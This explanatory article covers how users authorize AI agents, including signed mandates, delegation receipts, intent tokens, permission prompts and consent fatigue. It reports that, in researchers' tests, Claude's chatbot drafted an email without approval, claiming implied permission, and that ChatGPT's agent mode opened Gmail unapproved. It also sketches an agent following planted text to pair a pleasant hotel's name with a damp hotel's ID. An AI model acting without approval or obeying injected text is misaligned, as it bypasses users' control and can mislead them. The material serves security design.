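The family's travel contract in PC2 takes effect only once both sides have signed it. Several simpler proposals also start with the user signing a record of what the agent may do. Services or auditors then compare the agent's actions with that record. Most of these proposals use structured fields, but in PAuth the user signs the task as text.

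A digital signature applies to one exact text, because the signer's software signs a hash of that text, a short value that changes if anyone alters a single character.

### Showing whom the agent acts for

In *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, South, Marro and colleagues want services to be able to verify that they are dealing with an AI agent, that it acts for a particular person, and that this person has given it the necessary permissions. They add a signed credential to OAuth and OpenID Connect, a related standard for signing in. For a flight purchase, they recommend that the user authorize the agent at specific booking services, which store the card and can enforce a spending limit, instead of pasting card details and a budget into the prompt.

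The credential can also list what the agent cannot do. In one of their examples, a physician's text-only agent logs in to a medical portal with ordinary credentials and can't process a specialist's video assessment. The physician overlooks the agent's standard caveat and relies on an incomplete diagnosis. If the credential had listed this limitation, the portal could have asked for a human review.

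### What a payment mandate contains

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) uses signed records, called mandates, for shopping by AI agents. Google announced it in September 2025 and has since donated it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry group for authentication standards. *Whispers of Wealth* (2026) describes an older design with intent, cart and payment mandates. Version 0.2, described in AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, has only two kinds: a Checkout Mandate, which covers what the agent may buy, and a Payment Mandate, which covers how it may pay. A closed mandate approves one finished purchase, while an open one sets conditions for a purchase the agent will make later.

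If the user is present, a purchase works like this:

1. The agent fills a cart, and the merchant signs the items and prices.
2. The agent drafts both closed mandates.
3. A "trusted surface", a screen that runs on ordinary software with no language model, shows them to the user.
4. The user approves, for example with a fingerprint, and the trusted surface signs the mandates.
5. The merchant and the payment companies check the mandates and complete the purchase.

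If the user will be away, they approve open mandates that name the agent's key. The agent later signs the closed mandates itself, and the merchant and payment companies check them against the user's conditions.

The closed mandates contain these fields:

| Signed field | Mandate | Limit or evidence? |
|---|---|---|
| Type and version | Both | Checkable format |
| The merchant's signed checkout | Checkout | Items and prices are checkable; product descriptions and return policies are text kept as evidence |
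| Hash of that checkout | Both | Checkable |
| Merchant to pay | Payment | Checkable limit |
| Amount and currency | Payment | Checkable limit |
| Card or other payment method | Payment | Checkable limit |
| Company that initiates the payment (optional) | Payment | Checkable limit |
| Payment date (optional) | Payment | Checkable limit |
| Risk signals from the trusted surface (optional) | Payment | Evidence |
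| Time of creation (optional) | Both | Evidence |
| Expiry time (optional) | Both | Checkable limit |

*Beyond the Mandate* (2026) explains that both mandates contain the same hash, so a Payment Mandate for one checkout fails verification if it is used with another. Neither closed mandate has a field for what the user originally typed.

Open mandates are closer to the Lisbon request, since they can limit the merchants, the amount and the total budget. But the standard rule for items requires a list of acceptable product IDs, so the user could approve five particular hotel rooms but not "somewhere decent to stay". One of AP2's own examples is a request for two concert tickets "close to the main stage", and no standard condition covers that preference either. Developers can add new conditions, but each needs an exact procedure for evaluating it.

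Each item also has a title. The merchant's check compares only the IDs, but the user will probably read the titles. An agent that followed planted text might therefore draft a mandate that pairs the pleasant guesthouse's name with the damp hotel's ID. The standard check would not catch this, although a trusted surface that looked up the ID could.

AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* places how the agent works out what the user wants outside the protocol. It also forbids an agent to present another open mandate until it has received a rejection for the previous one. This rule is meant to prevent several purchases under one approval, but because AP2 treats the agent as a potential attacker, someone else has to keep a record of past purchases to enforce it.

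### A receipt for the company's instructions

The user's request is not the only text that directs an agent. The company that runs the agent also gives it instructions, which the user rarely sees and the company can change at any time. Nelson (2026), in *Delegation Receipt Protocol for AI Agent Authorization*, proposes that the user sign a receipt before the agent starts. The user's software then publishes the receipt to a log that allows additions but no changes. The main signed fields are:

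| Signed field | Contents | Limit or evidence? |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Allowed and denied pairs of an operation and a resource | Checkable limit |
| Boundaries | Prohibitions that the company cannot override | Checkable limit |
| Time window | Start and end times | Checkable limit |
| Hash of the company's instructions | Fingerprint of the text | Shows whether the text has changed |
| The company's instructions | The text itself, which may be stored elsewhere | Evidence |
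| User's public key | The key for checking the signature | Identifies the signing key |

Nelson bans ordinary language from the scope. The log provides the official time, so nobody can backdate a receipt by changing their computer's clock. Optional fields record fingerprints of the model and its tools, and a changed fingerprint blocks the agent. Goswami's *Agentic JWT* (2025) similarly identifies an agent by a hash of its prompt, tools and configuration, and uses a signed token to tie each of the agent's actions to the user's intent.

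None of the receipt's required fields contains the user's own request. If the company's instructions tell the agent to prefer hotels that pay commission, the receipt proves that those instructions were in force when the user signed, but not that the user noticed them.

To help users decide what to allow, Nelson suggests a trial run in which the agent simulates the task without real access. Software records everything the agent tries to use, drafts a scope from this record and shows the user a plain-language summary. The Lisbon user would learn that the agent needs a payment card and perhaps a passport scan. But a simulation might not include the conference hotel filling up, and the summary may describe a narrower scope than the one the user signs, as with Conseca's explanations.

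### Emails from the last 24 hours

Miller (2026), in *Zero-Trust Intent Protocol (ZTIP)*, proposes access tokens that contain a hash of a signed "intent object". This object has a verb such as "summarize", a scope, and optionally a description of the target and constraints. Miller rejects free text for the whole object because small differences in spacing change the hash and software can't compare the text with a tool call. With structured fields, the user's software also has to settle ambiguities before the user signs.

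In one example, the verb is "summarize" and the target is "unread emails from the last 24 hours". The scope lets the agent list and read emails, and a constraint forbids sending or deleting them. The 24-hour limit appears only in the target, which is a description for people. An agent that read three-year-old emails would stay within the scope and constraints but go beyond the signed description.

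Even a limit in a proper field may have no effect. Another example caps a bank transfer at $500, but under Miller's rules, a service ignores any constraint it doesn't recognize unless its own policy requires otherwise. A bank whose software doesn't recognize the maximum-amount field could accept the signature without applying the cap.

### What has become a standard

The receipt and the intent token are individual drafts submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards. Anyone can submit a draft, and the IETF has adopted neither as a standard. Drafts expire after six months unless someone updates them. Nelson's June version expires on 15 December 2026, and Miller's April version was due to expire on 29 October. AP2 has more institutional support, but FIDO's working groups are still standardizing it.

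The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) hasn't chosen among these proposals. Its February concept paper drew more than 600 formal responses (Galluzzo, 2026, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*). In August, NIST's *Back to the Future* recommended building on existing standards such as OAuth, giving agents their own identities and using short-lived, narrow credentials. It describes Rich Authorization Requests as one response to overly broad scopes and says more publications are planned. In September, NIST (2026) finalized guidelines on keeping access tokens from attackers, but that protection doesn't stop an agent from misreading its instructions.

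### Who, what and when, but not how to read it

A signature and a trustworthy log can establish which key signed which text and when. Whether they also show that the user approved the text depends on who controls the key. AP2 accepts signatures from the user's own key or from a trusted company that provides the agent. In the second case, the signature shows that the company vouches for the user's approval.

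Suppose the user signs "total under €1,200", and the agent books a flight and a room for €1,192. At the hotel, the user has to pay another €12 in tourist tax. The user says "total" included the tax, and the booking service says it didn't. They can disagree about this even if both accept that the signature is valid, the text is unchanged and the date is right. Checking the signature again can't settle this, but a court could ask what a reasonable person would have understood, as in agency law.

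AP2 describes mandates and receipts as evidence of what the user and the other parties saw. This evidence is useful if a merchant later changes the price or the user denies approving a purchase, but it doesn't show that the user understood the screen or that the information on it was true.

### Choosing a file gives permission to use it

Sometimes a user's choice already gives permission, so the app doesn't need to ask separately. When someone attaches a photo to a message through the operating system's file picker, choosing the photo lets the app use it without giving the app access to every other photo. Roesner, Kohno and colleagues (2012) called this approach *User-Driven Access Control*. They proposed buttons, called access control gadgets, that apps can display but only the user can press. Pressing a camera button, for example, gives the app access to the camera when the user wants to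 take a picture.

Like one of Hardy's capabilities, the user's choice both identifies something and grants permission to use it. This works for agents whenever the user can select a specific item, such as a passport scan to upload, a contact to email, or a hotel on a list. If trusted software shows the Lisbon user three rooms with prices and dates, clicking on one could authorize exactly that booking.

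The user can't point to a hotel that the agent has yet to find, though, and can't express "decent" with a click. Uploading the passport scan lets the agent read it, but doesn't settle which hotels may receive it. An agent that controls the user's mouse or browser might also press the button itself. The operating system would have to tell the agent's clicks apart from the user's, or show the button somewhere the agent can't reach, such as the user's phone.

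### How agents ask

*How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) surveys 21 proposals that let individual users set an agent's permissions. Michael and Roesner use an example much like the Lisbon trip to explain why one rule for everybody is not enough. A company might let an agent send passport details only to recognized airlines, but some users want a specialist travel service to have them and others don't want to share them at all.

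They looked for systems that demand little effort from users, express permissions formally, and enforce them without relying on a language model's judgement. Every proposal addressed at least one of these aims, but none fully achieved all three. Only six clearly let users change or revoke permissions later.

They also tried out five commercial agents in May and June 2026. Most either interrupted the user often or left decisions to a model that the user could barely control:

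- ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode asked for approval of every action that involved a permission, and the researchers found no way to approve actions in advance.
- ChatGPT's agent mode, which controls a remote browser, had no permission settings for that browser. It opened Gmail without the approval that chat mode required.
- Claude's chatbot had a setting called "Needs approval", but it sometimes approved actions itself. In one case, it created an email draft without asking, and its explanation was that the user's prompt had implied permission.
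- Claude Cowork, a desktop agent, kept its access to a folder in old sessions, and the researchers found no way to revoke this within the app.
- Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, could let a model review its actions. This was off by default, but turning it on applied it to every tool in the session.

The researchers did these walkthroughs without seeing the companies' code, and the products may have changed since. Still, the walkthroughs show that "approved" in an agent's log can mean that the user clicked a button, that the user chose a setting weeks ago, or that a model inferred permission when the user had done neither, so an auditor would need to know which of these happened.

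### Do people check before they approve?

Asking for approval too often can make it meaningless. NIST warns of "consent fatigue" and compares it to an attack in which criminals send a person login requests until the person accepts one. When people have learned to click "allow" just to keep an agent moving, their approval no longer provides the accountability it was meant to provide.

Phone users often grant permissions without paying attention to them. In *Android Permissions* (2012), Felt, Ha and colleagues surveyed 308 Android users online and observed 25 in a laboratory. Only 17% of participants in each study paid attention to the permissions when they installed an app. Anthropic reported in 2026 that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approve 93% of permission requests.

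The 93% figure alone doesn't show that people are careless, because most of the requests may deserve approval. Suppose 5 out of 100 requests are harmful and a user refuses 7. The refusals could include all five harmful requests or none. A better test would plant harmful requests among ordinary ones and count how many of the harmful ones people approve. It should also vary how often the agent asks, since someone who catches a bad request on its own may miss it after 30 harmless ones.

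### Approving the plan or each action

One way to reduce the number of requests is to have the user approve a plan. NIST mentions approved "flight plans" as one approach that AI companies are developing. For the Lisbon trip, the two methods catch different mistakes:

| What happens | If the user approves each action | If the user approves a plan once |
|---|---|---|
| The flight home leaves before the conference ends | The flight request may look fine by itself | The user can compare the dates |
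| Several small costs exceed the budget | Each request may look affordable | The user sees the total |
| A second hotel asks for the passport scan | The user sees the new recipient | The agent must ask again if the plan names the recipients, but not if it only says "hotels" |
| The chosen room sells out | The next request names another hotel | The agent has to return with a new plan |
| The user is asleep | The agent waits at the next action | The agent can continue within the plan |

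A plan's usefulness depends on its details. If the agent asks for approval before it searches, the plan might be "find a decent hotel and book it", which adds nothing to the original request. If it asks after the search but before the first payment, it can show the specific flight, room, dates and total, and who will receive the passport details. The user can then look at the room and judge whether it is decent, so the software doesn't need to define "decent".

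An exact plan may fail within minutes if the room sells out, so the user could approve alternatives in advance, such as any of three named hotels for up to €850. An open AP2 mandate could express this because the agent would already know the rooms' product IDs. If the first hotel filled up overnight, the agent could book the second without waking the user. It would need to ask again only if all three were full.
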